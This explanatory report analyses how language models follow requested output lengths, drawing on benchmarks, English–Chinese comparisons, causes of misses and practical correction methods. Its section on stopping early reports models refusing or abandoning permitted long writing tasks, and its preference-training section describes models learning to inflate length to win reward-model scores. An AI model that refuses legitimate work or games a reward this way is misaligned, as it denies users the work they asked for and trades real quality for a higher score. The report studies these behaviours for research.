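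The table shows their results for a story with 100 sections. The paper's accuracy figures imply a total target of about 20,000 words.

| Model | Average words | Standard deviation | Relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 2,866 | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 326 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 41 | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 3 | 2% |

A model can produce consistent lengths and still fall far short of the target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output length varied very little, but at 176 words it was less than 1% of the requested story, a pattern that He and colleagues call "pseudo-stability". LongWriter-8B varied the most, partly because it attempted the task and some runs got much further than others. Typical failures were stopping after a few sections or skipping from an early section to the last one. The models with the most variable lengths also tended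 to write worse text.

If lengths roughly follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third. The difference between 45% and 34% could therefore be chance, but both are too far from 2% for chance to explain the gap.

The models in the table are old, and *MA-Bench* suggests that some newer ones are far more consistent in length. All 50 briefs that GPT-6 Astra wrote with the 3,000-word limit were within 8% of its average length, though they covered ten different crises. Claude Opus 5's lengths varied more, and its longest brief was almost twice its average.

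Neither study measures variation at 300 words, but a simple calculation shows how it would affect the share of answers within 10% of the target. Suppose a model's answers average exactly 300 words and their lengths follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 15 words, about 95% of answers would fall between 270 and 330 words. With a standard deviation of 30, 68% would, so the model would miss about one request in three even though its average is exactly right. With a standard deviation of 60, only 38% would fall in that range. If the average dropped to 280 words and the standard deviation were 30, the share would be 58%.

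## Comparing requests in Chinese and English

Most of the *LIFEBENCH* averages above combine English and Chinese answers, which hides large differences between the two languages for some models. GPT-4o mini, for example, averaged about 253 words when asked for exactly 256 in English, but about 338 characters when asked for exactly 256 in Chinese.

Zhang and colleagues report in their main text that nearly all models did worse in Chinese, and that most tended to write too much. In their appendix on language, they also report that Chinese answers ran longer, but they say that neither language was consistently better, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

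### What the deviations show

The appendix gives each model's average signed deviation for exact requests in each language. The table summarises these figures for 19 of the 26 models, leaving out both Gemini 2.0 models, DeepSeek-R1 and four small open models.

| Target | Median deviation, English | Median deviation, Chinese | Models that ran longer in Chinese | Models closer to target in English | Models closer to target in Chinese |
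| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | +3% | +20% | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| 32 | +1% | +5% | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| 64 | +1% | +1% | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| 128 | −1% | +18% | 17 | 14 | 4 |
| 256 | +7% | +22% | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| 512 | +18% | +20% | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,024 | +5% | +1% | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| 2,048 | −3% | −9% | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| 4,096 | −23% | −12% | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| 8,192 | −61% | −34% | 18 | 1 | 18 |

Chinese and English lengths are measured in different units, so they are compared here relative to the target. At every target, most models' responses were longer in Chinese. At 128 and 256, the extra length usually took them further past the target. At 8,192, where nearly all models fell short in English, it brought them closer.

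Answers that are too long and too short can cancel out in these signed averages, but for many models the average miss over both languages rules that out. Each language supplied half the tasks, so this combined figure is the mean of the English and Chinese average misses. GPT-4o mini's combined miss at 256 was 18%. Its Chinese answers were 32% too long on average, so its average miss in Chinese was at least 32%, and its average miss in English was at most about 4%.

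The same calculation shows that at least ten of the 19 models were more accurate in English at the 256 target, and at least one, Doubao-1.5-Pro, was more accurate in Chinese. At 8,192, at least 14 were more accurate in Chinese, and the figures don't show that any model was more accurate in English. So the appendix is right that models aren't always more accurate in the same language. The main text may be right about scores averaged over all ten targets, but that average isn't a reliable guide to accuracy for a request of 8,000 characters.

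The gap also depends on the model.

| Model | English, 128 | Chinese, 128 | English, 256 | Chinese, 256 | English, 512 | Chinese, 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | −4% | +39% | −1% | +32% | +12% | +28% |
| GPT-4o | −2% | +34% | +12% | +22% | +10% | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +5% | +33% | +7% | +31% | +21% | +16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3% | +29% | +1% | +2% | −6% | −5% |
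| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1% | +4% | +4% | +6% | +27% | +45% |
| Qwen3-32B | −13% | −6% | −5% | −1% | −10% | −6% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | −14% | +6% | −14% | +2% | −19% | +3% |
| o3-mini | 0% | −9% | +1% | −10% | +1% | −9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap almost disappears between 128 and 256, so a result at one target may not hold even at double the length.

Zhang and colleagues infer from their Length Score charts that models do slightly better in their "native" language. The deviations partly support this. At a target of 256, the three models that came closer in Chinese (Doubao-1.5-Pro, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B) all have Chinese developers. But six other models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek-V3, came closer in English.

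o3-mini is unusual in writing too little in Chinese. One possible reason is punctuation, which the benchmark doesn't count. A model that aimed for 256 characters including punctuation would fall about 11% short if it used one mark for every eight characters, and o3-mini fell 10% short. However, it was within 2% of the target at 16 and 32 characters, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

### Different tasks in each language

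The English and Chinese halves of the test differ in their sources and tasks as well as in language. The English questions came from Quora, Stack Exchange, WikiHow and Yahoo Answers, and the Chinese ones from a Chinese WikiHow dataset and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. The English creative writing tasks included film scripts and Reddit story prompts, while 25 of the 60 Chinese ones asked for an article based on the title of a post on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat. Half of the Chinese documents to summarise were speeches, news and commentary from the platform Xuexi Qiangguo, which had no English equivalent.

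A model might write too much for a WeChat article in any language. If so, its Chinese average would rise even if it controlled length equally well in Chinese and English.

The reasoning problems avoid most of this confound. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 40 in Chinese and 40 in English with the same meaning. But their analysis by task combines the languages, and their analysis by language combines the tasks, so neither shows how models did on the matched problems in each language. Because the tasks are public, anyone can rerun that subset. Comparing the languages at a target length of 256 would take 80 prompts per model, and covering all ten targets would take 800.

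### How much 300 characters can hold

Even when the problems are matched, the amount of content requested differs, because 300 Chinese characters hold much less than 300 English words. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of tests for AI agents, reports the lengths of translated texts in characters. The Chinese version was 36% as long as the English one for a set of policy documents, 30% for error messages, and 66% for descriptions of software tools.

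At five or six characters per word including the space, 300 English words take up 1,500 to 1,800 characters. If the 36% figure applied, a Chinese translation would have about 540 to 650 characters, and a 300-character Chinese text would hold about as much as 140 to 170 English words. The ratio depends on the material, since it was 66% for tool descriptions.

With a target of 8,192, GPT-4o wrote about 980 words in English and 1,390 characters in Chinese, so by the benchmark's measure it did slightly better in Chinese. But at the ratio above, 1,390 characters hold only as much as 640 to 770 English words, so the Chinese text probably had less content.

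A model could also miss the requested length because a Chinese character carries less content than an English word. If it planned as much material for "300字" (300 characters) as for 300 English words, it would write about 540 to 650 characters, overshooting by roughly 80–120%. A model that planned 300 characters' worth of material for a 300-word English request would write only 140 to 170 words.

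No known study tests this hypothesis, and the *LIFEBENCH* figures don't suggest that models consistently carry over the English amount. The median Chinese overshoot at a target length of 256 was 22%, and none of the eight models in the table exceeded 32%. A model could still carry over the English amount some of the time. A tester could check this by plotting the individual lengths. A separate cluster near 600 characters would support the hypothesis, while a single cluster near 370 would suggest another cause.

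### An exam letter of about 100 words

Few published tests use 左右 ("around"). One appears in *深度推理模型写高考英语作文谁更强?* (2025), an article by 新京报贝壳财经, the business desk of the *Beijing News*. In June 2025, its reporter gave six reasoning models the English writing task from that year's Beijing university entrance exam. The instructions, in Chinese, were to write a letter in English advising a friend called Jim on a proposal for a United Nations youth campaign. The required length was 词数100左右 ("around 100 words"), not counting the opening, "Dear Jim", and the ending, "Yours, Li Hua", which the exam supplied.

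The article prints all six letters. The table gives their lengths under the exam's rule, with each hyphenated word counted once.

| Model | Words | Deviation | Within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 | +30% | no |
| ERNIE X1 | 108 | +8% | yes |
| Qwen3 | 100 | 0% | yes |
| Hunyuan T1 | 89 | −11% | no |
| Spark X1 | 89 | −11% | no |
| o3 | 85 | −15% | no |

The letters average 100.2 words, but only two of the six are within 10% of the target. Under the rule, the five words in the opening and ending don't count. Including them would bring Hunyuan T1, Spark X1 and o3 within 10% and push ERNIE X1 out, so four letters would pass instead of two. Some models may have counted them, but the article doesn't include their working.

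Two English teachers marked the letters without knowing which model had written each one. Han Xianchang took a point off DeepSeek R1's letter for clearly exceeding the "word limit", although the exam had asked for an approximate length. Zhao Wenjia said a real candidate might not have time to write so much. Neither teacher complained about the length of the 85-word letter, though both found its reasons too shallow. These comments are a small piece of evidence about how readers apply 左右, and they don't show at what length either teacher would have started to object.

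Six letters are weak evidence about the models. Each model wrote one letter on one topic, so DeepSeek R1's 130 words could have been an unusually long attempt. Even if all six models had the same chance of passing, two passes out of six would be compatible with any chance from about 4% to 78%. The prompt was in Chinese and the answers were in English, so the test doesn't show how well the models control the length of Chinese text. The models are from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

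### Another test in both languages

Xie and Lee tested exact lengths from 1 to 1,000 words or characters. Their prompts left the topic open in both languages, so differences between datasets can't explain their results. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to number every word or character as it wrote, its error stayed under 10 words in English but reached 50 characters in Chinese. With the same kind of prompt, DeepSeek-V3's error was close to zero in English, but in Chinese it reached a quarter of the target for lengths up to about 700 characters.

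Keeping count may therefore be harder in Chinese, perhaps because one token can contain several characters. But these results come from a special format with a visible countdown, and Xie and Lee used it for exact requests.

### Building matched prompts

A fair comparison needs the same topics in both languages. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, a study of debates between models, Lai (2026) translated 71 English motions with one model, translated them back into English with another, and had a third judge whether the meaning had survived. Lai then checked the results by hand. The main analysis kept the doubtful translations, and a separate one tested whether removing them changed the findings. The same method would work for 20 writing topics, though a topic that is familiar in only one of the languages should be excluded even if its translation is perfect.

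The language of the prompt and the language of the answer can each affect length, so it helps to vary them separately. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) did this with English and Norwegian. Measured in words, answers were generally longest when both prompt and answer were in English, and shortest when an English prompt asked for a Norwegian answer. The two conditions with Norwegian prompts fell in between. The gap between the languages was much smaller in tokens than in words. These results show how long the answers were, not how close they came to a requested length, but the same design can be applied directly to Chinese.

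| Prompt | Answer | Length instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | a text of around 300 English words |
| English | Chinese | a text of around 300 Chinese characters |
| Chinese | Chinese | 一篇300个汉字左右的短文 |
| Chinese | English | 一篇300个英文单词左右的短文 |

The last two instructions ask for a short text, one of around 300 Chinese characters (汉字) and the other of around 300 English words (英文单词). Naming the unit removes the ambiguity in "300 words in Chinese". Most users would write 300字左右, so the test should include that wording too. The counter has to use the same unit as the request. Yuan's checking program does this, counting English words when a Chinese prompt asks for them.

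If the task involves a source document, both versions should use translations of the same one. The Chinese version will be shorter, which could affect the results. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* checked for this by padding the Chinese material to the length of the English original and rerunning the test. The agents' success rate changed by only 0.24 percentage points, so the shorter text didn't explain the differences between languages. A short prompt about street trees doesn't need this control.

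#### Choosing the Chinese target

Asking for 300 words in English and 300 characters in Chinese tests whether a model can hit the same count in both languages. To ask for the same amount of content, a tester needs to request more characters in Chinese, perhaps 600. The tester can find the right figure by translating a few 300-word texts of the same kind into Chinese and counting the characters.

Both Chinese targets are worth running because they also test whether models carry over the English amount. A model that does so would write about 600 characters for 300字左右 and about 1,200 for 600字左右. A model that defaults to one length would write about the same amount for both. One that miscounts by a fixed percentage might write 360 and 720 characters.

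#### Isolating the approximator

If a model overshoots 300字左右 by 19% and "around 300 words" by 3%, it may be misinterpreting 左右, or it may write too much in Chinese whatever the instruction. To find out which, the tester needs to request an explicit range in each language, such as "between 270 and 330 words" and 270到330字. The results below are invented.

| Length instruction | English | Chinese |
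| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 300 | +3% | +19% |
| Between 270 and 330 | +1% | +15% |

The gap between Chinese and English is 16 percentage points when requests use an approximator and 14 when they state a range. The approximators therefore account for only 2 points of the gap, or (19 − 15) − (3 − 1), and replacing 左右 with an explicit range would barely help. If the Chinese range request had come out at +2%, the approximators would account for 15 points, and misreading 左右 would be the leading explanation.

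The tester should do this calculation separately for each topic before averaging, as Lai did with debate motions. If a topic invites long answers in both languages, its effect on length then largely cancels out. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can repeatedly draw a new set of topics at random from the original ones, allowing repeats and keeping each topic's answers together, and recalculate the average each time.

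## Finding why a model wrote too little or too much

If a model is asked for around 300 words and writes 247, the word count alone doesn't show why. Miscounting, misreading, habit and early stopping each have distinct signs, but some of the best-known evidence for miscounting fits other causes equally well.

### What models report about their own length

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can accurately report how much they have written. They took 60 of their tasks, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words, and told each model to end its answer with the actual number of words, not the number requested. The models typically wrote too much at short targets and reported fewer words than they had written, while at long targets they wrote too little and reported more words than they had written.

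Miscounting would be a good explanation for a model writing too much or too little. A model with a target of 128 words will write too much if it estimates that it has written 130 words when it has written 160, and it will stop too soon if it overestimates how much it has written.

However, a model could produce the same results without counting. Suppose it writes 600 words whatever the request, then reports the number in the prompt. With a target of 128, it writes too much and reports too few words. With a target of 4,096, it writes too little and reports too many. Both texts miss the target because the model writes its habitual length. Real models showed some of this behavior. Their reported counts were closer to the requested length than their texts were, and GLM-4-9B-Chat just repeated the requested number.

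The same problem affects comparisons between models. o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported their lengths most accurately and were also among the best at hitting the target. But any model that hits the target can give an accurate report by repeating it. o1-mini's reports are more informative. At long targets its answers were far too short, so copying the request would have made its reports too high, but Zhang and colleagues found that it consistently reported fewer words than it had written.

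In a second experiment, models had to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most kept the gaps close to 100 words at short and moderate target lengths. At longer ones, some became inaccurate, and the gaps in Qwen2.5-7B's answers ranged from about 50 to 800 words. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode stayed accurate at every target length. Most of these models could therefore measure out 100 words when told to, but they may not do so in ordinary writing.

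A reasoning model's working can show a miscount. Zhang and colleagues printed parts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working on a request to expand a short story to exactly 1,024 words. The model drafted the story and counted it passage by passage. Of the first twelve counts, only three are right if a hyphenated word counts as one. For example, the model counted 19 words in a passage of 23, and 10 in a sentence of nine. The errors nearly cancel out, since the twelve counts total 162 and the passages have 165 words. The model eventually settled on a total of exactly 1,024, but its final answer had 1,088 words. It was clearly aiming for the right length, so the error came from its counting or from changes it made while writing out the final version.

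### Whether miscounting causes the miss

Xiao and colleagues avoided the copying problem by separating the writing from the estimating. They had three small models summarise government reports at random target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens, which gave 1,000 summaries. They then showed each summary to the model that had written it and asked it to estimate the length. The average error in the estimate grew with the summary's length, and so did the gap between that length and the target.

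*TASE* (2025), a multilingual test of how well models handle the units of text, found a similar decline both when models counted the length of a sentence and when they wrote one of a set length. Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at writing sentences of a set length below 25 words, but got worse quickly beyond that. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 counted short sentences well but did worse on longer ones. OpenAI's o3 was the exception, so the decline isn't inevitable.

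Two errors that both grow with length will be correlated even if neither causes the other. If a model misjudges the length of finished texts by 15% and independently misses its target lengths by 20%, both errors, measured in words, will be three times as large at 300 words as at 100. It is better to compare texts with the same target length and check whether the ones whose length the model misjudges most also miss the target by the most.

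Xiao and colleagues report one comparison that text length can't easily explain. Llama-3.1-8B estimated length much better in words than in tokens, and it also followed word targets better. On the government reports, it missed targets of 100 to 400 words by an average of 33 words, and targets of 100 to 400 tokens by an average of 109 tokens. Even at one and a half tokens per word, a 33-word miss is only about 50 tokens. Still, the model has probably seen far more requests for words than for tokens, which could have separately improved its ability to estimate length in words and to follow word targets.

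Giving the model its true length as it writes is a stronger test than any correlation. Xiao and colleagues interrupted the same three models at the ends of sentences and inserted the true running count. With word targets, this cut the average miss by 30% to 83% across all six combinations of model and task. Qwen3-8B's average miss on the government reports fell from 61 words to 21. With token targets, the count made Qwen3-4B slightly worse but helped the other two models.

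This is good evidence that poor tracking causes part of the error in length, at least in small models asked for a specific length. It isn't conclusive, because the inserted count also reminds the model every sentence or so that length matters. A tester could separate the two effects by inserting a false count, such as 240 when the model has written 200 words. If the model then stops about 40 words early, it is using the number. If its length doesn't change, the improvement comes from the reminder.

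The internal evidence has a similar gap. In Qwen3-4B's answers to maths problems, the estimate of remaining length that Merzouk and colleagues found inside models rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. It barely changed at comparable points without "Wait". The jump seems to reflect a revised estimate of how much is left to write, but the probe might simply be responding to the word itself. To show that the model relies on the estimate, researchers would need to remove or swap the signal during normal writing and see whether the answer ends at a different point.

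### Habitual length and where it comes from

The prompt alone gives a lot of information about how long a model's answer will be. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each maths problem in a test set ten times. An answer typically differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens, whereas guessing one length for every problem gave an average error of 59 tokens. Much of the variation in length therefore came from differences between the problems rather than from chance. A simple statistical model that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement over that single guess.

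Training can shift these habits. In preference training, people or models compare pairs of answers, and developers use the results to build a reward model, which scores new answers. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One common method, GRPO, converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

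Suppose four answers of 250, 300, 400 and 500 words score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training favours the two longer ones. This is reasonable if the extra words were useful, but if the reward model gives long answers higher scores just for their length, the language model learns to write more without writing better.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how large the effect can be. They trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning turned off, on prompts from a public collection of human preferences. The table shows the results on two tests of chat answers.

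| Model and test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Alpaca-Eval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca-Eval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Answers at least doubled in length every time, and on one test Qwen3-4B's score fell. The gains didn't require the extra text. When Li and colleagues also took length into account in the reward, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with 1,178 tokens, almost exactly its original length.

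Outputs don't always grow this much. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used the same reward model with different prompts and a different training method. Qwen3-4B's output grew by only 11%, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens, and GLM-4.7-Flash's grew by 10%. These totals include the reasoning before the answer, so they don't show how much the answers themselves grew.

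Training can also shorten a model's answers. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), a model wrote longer answers after training on two datasets together, but much shorter ones after training on only one of them. The paper also attributes changes in length to the training formula, which can favour certain lengths even when the reward has no term for length.

None of these experiments asked for a particular number of words. The closest evidence comes from the study by Weng and colleagues, in which both models got worse at IFBench, an instruction-following test, while their creative writing improved greatly. GLM-4.7-Flash's IFBench score fell from 53.0 to 40.1. This fits the idea that training for general quality can weaken the effect of specific instructions, but the score doesn't separate length instructions from other kinds. A trained preference for long answers also explains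 overshooting better than it explains why a model would write 247 words when asked for 300.

#### Measuring the pull of a habit

To detect a habit, a tester can change the number and see how much the length changes. In a simple model, the answer's length A is a mixture of the target T and a habitual length H:

A = w × T + (1 − w) × H

The weight w is 1 if the target alone sets the length and 0 if it has no effect. In the invented cover-letter example, the model wrote 310 words when asked for around 150 and 340 when asked for around 500. The target rose by 350 words and the answer by 30, so w is 30 ÷ 350, or about 0.09. Solving for H gives 325 words, close to the 320 the model wrote with no target.

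The calculation also helps distinguish a habit from a consistent miscount. A model that always stops at 80% of the target would write 120 and 400 words for those two requests, which gives a w of 0.8 and an H of zero, so no habitual length is affecting the answers. A model that treats "around" as a ceiling and stays 20% below it would give the same result. Those two causes can be distinguished only by changing the wording or using a word counter.

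The weight w can change with the target. When the target rose from 512 to 1,024 words, GPT-4o's average English answer in *LIFEBENCH* grew from about 560 to 950 words, so w was 0.76. When the target rose from 1,024 to 8,192, the average grew by only about 30 words, so w was less than 0.01. A tester interested in 300-word answers should therefore use targets on either side of 300, such as 200 and 400.

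### When a new word works better than "ensure"

A model that can write the requested length may still not do so because the instruction has too little effect. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe an experiment that seems to show this. They gave Gemma, an open model from Google, broad instructions such as requests for recipes, and added "Ensure that the response is between 400-600 words" or the same sentence with 600–1,000 words. Gemma never met either requirement on the instructions they tested.

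Hewitt and colleagues then invented a word to replace "ensure". They added one new token to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model. The training data paired responses that met the length requirement with responses that didn't, and training adjusted the embedding to make Gemma favour the ones that did. Many more of Gemma's responses to new instructions then met the requirement.

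Because nothing else in Gemma changed, the model must already have been able to write 400 to 1,000 words, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of ability. It doesn't necessarily follow that the ordinary word "ensure" failed to activate an existing skill.

The new word may instead just mean "write more". Gemma's usual answers were too short for both ranges, so training on responses that met them would have rewarded longer answers. The word may have had this effect without making the length of Gemma's answers depend more on the number in the request. Hewitt and colleagues compare their method to soft prompting, which trains embeddings to change a model's behaviour without trying to give them a readable meaning. Merzouk and colleagues made Llama's maths answers longer by shifting its internal activations, without giving it a length request, so a model can write more without getting better at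 interpreting requests.

Some evidence suggests that learned words can have a more flexible meaning. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for responses that Gemma would rate highly. When they put "extremely not" in front of it, Gemma's ratings of its own responses averaged 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for "extremely" alone, although they hadn't trained the word with a negative. The word for length might combine with other words in the same way, but this experiment doesn't show that.

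Small changes to the prompt could show what the new word means. If it means "follow this number", it should produce an answer of about 80 words when the prompt asks for 70 to 90, and have little effect when the prompt gives no number. If it means "write more", it should lengthen the answer in both cases. Comparing the word's effect on the two original ranges would also help. If answers averaged about 600 words for both ranges, they could meet either one by chance, whereas averages of 500 and 800 would show that the number still mattered.

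Even the favourable interpretation wouldn't prove that Gemma misread the instruction, because the prompts stated both ends of the range, so it had nothing to infer. The experiment also used a 2024 model and didn't test the word "around". It does show that failing with one wording is weak evidence that a model can't write to a requested length, which the WISE results on reworded exact requests also suggest.

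### Stopping early and refusing

Some answers are short because the model declines to write the full length. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a direct refusal, where the model writes an apology and almost nothing else, from a partial attempt, where it writes that the request is too long and then gives an outline or an opening. In one example, o1-mini replied that 8,192 words was too long for a single response, then began a story and offered to continue it later.

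On exact requests, refusals and partial attempts were negligible up to 1,024 words and still rare at 2,048. At 4,096, they made up less than 5% of most models' answers. At 8,192, they averaged more than 10% across all models and were close to 50% for o1-mini and o3-mini. o3-mini mostly refused outright, while o1-mini mostly made partial attempts. The Llama models refused or made partial attempts least often.

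These rates are approximate because a program searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and 字数限制 ("word limit"). An answer containing one of these phrases counted as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words and as a partial attempt if it had more. A long story in which a character says "I'm sorry" would count as a partial attempt, and an answer that stopped at 1,000 words without comment would count as neither.

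Silent stops matter more than refusals for many models. GPT-4o's output, for example, levels off near 1,000 words, which is far too low for occasional refusals to explain. Zhang and colleagues found part of the reason by varying only the requested length in prompts to four open models. For Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, the end marker became less probable as the target rose to 2,048 words. At very long targets, the relationship often reversed in all four models, and the end marker became more probable as the target rose.

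#### Inability, training or reluctance

o3-mini plainly could write more than it did at the 8,192 target, since its English answers were more than twice as long when the target was only 4,096. GPT-4o mini could also go much further with help. On creative tasks with an outline to follow, its average miss at 8,192 words was 16%, compared with 85% across all tasks without one. A short answer to a long request therefore doesn't show the most that a model can write.

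In one appendix, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the refusals are a side effect of safety training, since OpenAI's models refused most often and a long story isn't harmful. In another, they test this on four base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to be assistants. If later training caused the problem, base models shouldn't have it.

When asked for exactly 8,192 words, the base models averaged between 567 and 1,090. Between 1.5% and 4% of their answers were direct refusals, and partial attempts ranged from 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B to 18.1% for GLM-4-9B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shortfall begins in pretraining, the first stage of learning from large amounts of text, possibly because that text includes too few long documents.

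The conclusion is plausible for short answers. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 913 words, while the assistant version averaged about 2,100 on the same tasks, so later training evidently didn't take away an ability to write at length. The evidence is weaker for refusals. A base model doesn't behave like an assistant by default, so the researchers put examples in the prompt to show it how to respond. Those examples could have led it to apologize like an assistant or to keep its answers short. The pretraining text may also have included conversations with earlier chatbots. Pretraining and later training could both contribute, and the base-model results don't explain why o3-mini refused so much more often than other models.

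These results may not carry over to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can write far more.

### From symptom to likely cause

The table applies to repeated answers, and each check changes one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text breaks off in mid-sentence | A maximum set in the software | Look for the stop code "max_tokens" |
| The working gives 300 as a limit and the answer stays below it | Misreading | Ask for 270 to 330 words instead |
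| The working aims for 300 but gives a wrong count for the draft | Miscounting | Recount the draft with a program |
| The answer states a count of 300 but has 240 words | Unclear, as the model may have copied the request | Ask for an estimate in a new conversation that doesn't mention 300 |
| Targets of 200 and 400 produce nearly the same length | Habitual length | Compare with answers to a prompt without a target |
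| Every answer is about 20% short, whatever the target | Miscounting, or reading "around" as a ceiling | Provide a word counter; a miscount should mostly disappear |
| One wording fails and another with the same meaning works | The wording has too little effect, or the model misreads it | Try both wordings with smaller and larger targets |
| The length stops growing beyond a certain target | Early stopping, or a limit on what the model can write | Supply an outline and see whether the answer gets longer |
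| The model apologises, or offers to continue later | Refusal or a partial attempt | Ask for one part at a time |

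## Correcting length without retraining the model

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the request, count the words in the answer and ask for a revision. For a text of around 300 words, this is usually enough. More elaborate methods make the model count as it writes or steer its choice of tokens. These require more computing power or more control over the software, and some make the text worse.

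### Restating the request

The easiest remedy is to replace "around 300 words" with "between 270 and 330 words", or 300字左右 with 270到330字. This states the tolerance explicitly, so it should help when the model misreads the instruction. It won't help when the model can't track the length of its output. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters exceeded the stated word range in 744 of 800 descriptions before any training for the task. The prompts also restricted vocabulary, grammar and the number of sentences, which may have made the range harder to follow.

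A user can also ask for a structure, such as four paragraphs of about 75 words each. Models have long been better at counting large units than small ones. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Fabian Retkowski and Alexander Waibel had Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, summarise video transcripts. When asked for five sentences, it wrote exactly five 96% of the time, and when asked for eight bullet points, it wrote exactly eight 99% of the time. When asked for 200 words, it came within 10% of that only 27% of the time.

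The number of sentences doesn't determine the number of words, though. Llama's one-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, and its eight-sentence summaries averaged 22 words per sentence, so eight times as many sentences gave only 3.4 times as many words. The request should therefore give both the number of paragraphs and the size of each. No known study tests this on 300-word texts.

Kalibhat and colleagues list limits on sentences or characters as unreliable for GPT-5, which seems to contradict the advice about structure. However, their test counted only answers under 50 words as successes. Llama's three-sentence summaries averaged 92 words, so a model could follow "4 sentences" perfectly and still fail.

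OpenAI's help page on response length also suggests including example answers of the desired length. The evidence that this helps is mixed. When Xiao and colleagues added one example to the prompt, Qwen3-8B's average miss fell from 55 words to 39 on biographies but rose from 61 to 141 on summaries of government reports.

Software settings offer only rough control. According to OpenAI, the "verbosity" setting for its GPT-5 models influences the level of detail but doesn't impose a limit, and there is no setting for a minimum length. A token limit may have to cover a model's reasoning as well as its answer, so Anthropic's sample code for Claude Haiku 5.5 leaves room for the reasoning.

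### Calibrating the target

If a model consistently writes too little, the user can ask for more than they want. Suppose a model averages 240 words when asked for around 300. That is 80% of the target, so the obvious correction is to ask for 300 ÷ 0.8 = 375 words.

That correction assumes that the answer grows in proportion to the target, which a second measurement can check. If the same model averages 290 words when asked for 400, then asking for 100 more words produces only 50 more. To gain the missing 60 words, the user has to ask for 120 more, or 420 in total. A request for 375 would yield only about 278. In general,

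new target = T₁ + (goal − A₁) × (T₂ − T₁) ÷ (A₂ − A₁)

where T₁ and T₂ are the two targets tested and A₁ and A₂ are the average lengths they produced.

Calibration doesn't require knowing why the model misses the requested length. A model that treats the request as a maximum and one that miscounts may both write about 300 words when asked for 375, so the same correction can work for both. Its accuracy depends on the measurements used to calculate it. If individual answers typically vary by 30 words, an average of 20 answers is typically off by about 7 words.

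Retkowski and Waibel fitted a curve to Llama's summaries and used it to adjust the targets. The table shows how often the summaries came within 10% of the desired length.

| Length wanted | Average, plain request | Within 10% | Adjusted request | Average, adjusted | Within 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 words | 98 | 84% | 113 | 107 | 62% |
| 150 words | 137 | 56% | 188 | 164 | 49% |
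| 200 words | 170 | 27% | 250 | 209 | 50% |

The adjustment helped only at 200 words. At 100 there was hardly anything to correct, and at 150 the adjustment turned a shortfall of 13 words into an excess of 14. Calibration is therefore worthwhile only when the average error is large.

Even at 200 words, half of the summaries still missed the range of 180 to 220, because calibration moves the average but doesn't reduce the variation between answers. The adjusted summaries had a standard deviation of 30 words, so only about half would have fallen within the range even if their average had been exactly 200.

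Other people can't simply reuse the published curve. For a target of 300 words, it gives a request for about 236, even though Llama already wrote too little at 200. The curve probably fails at that length because few of the summaries it was based on were that long.

A correction that works in one language may also fail in another. In *LIFEBENCH*, GPT-4o mini overshot a target of 256 Chinese characters by 32%. If the overshoot is proportional, a user would have had to ask for about 194 characters to get 256, while the English request needed no change. Any new model version, type of text or language needs its own measurements.

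The adjustment didn't seem to harm the text. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the adjusted summaries to the plain ones 53.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

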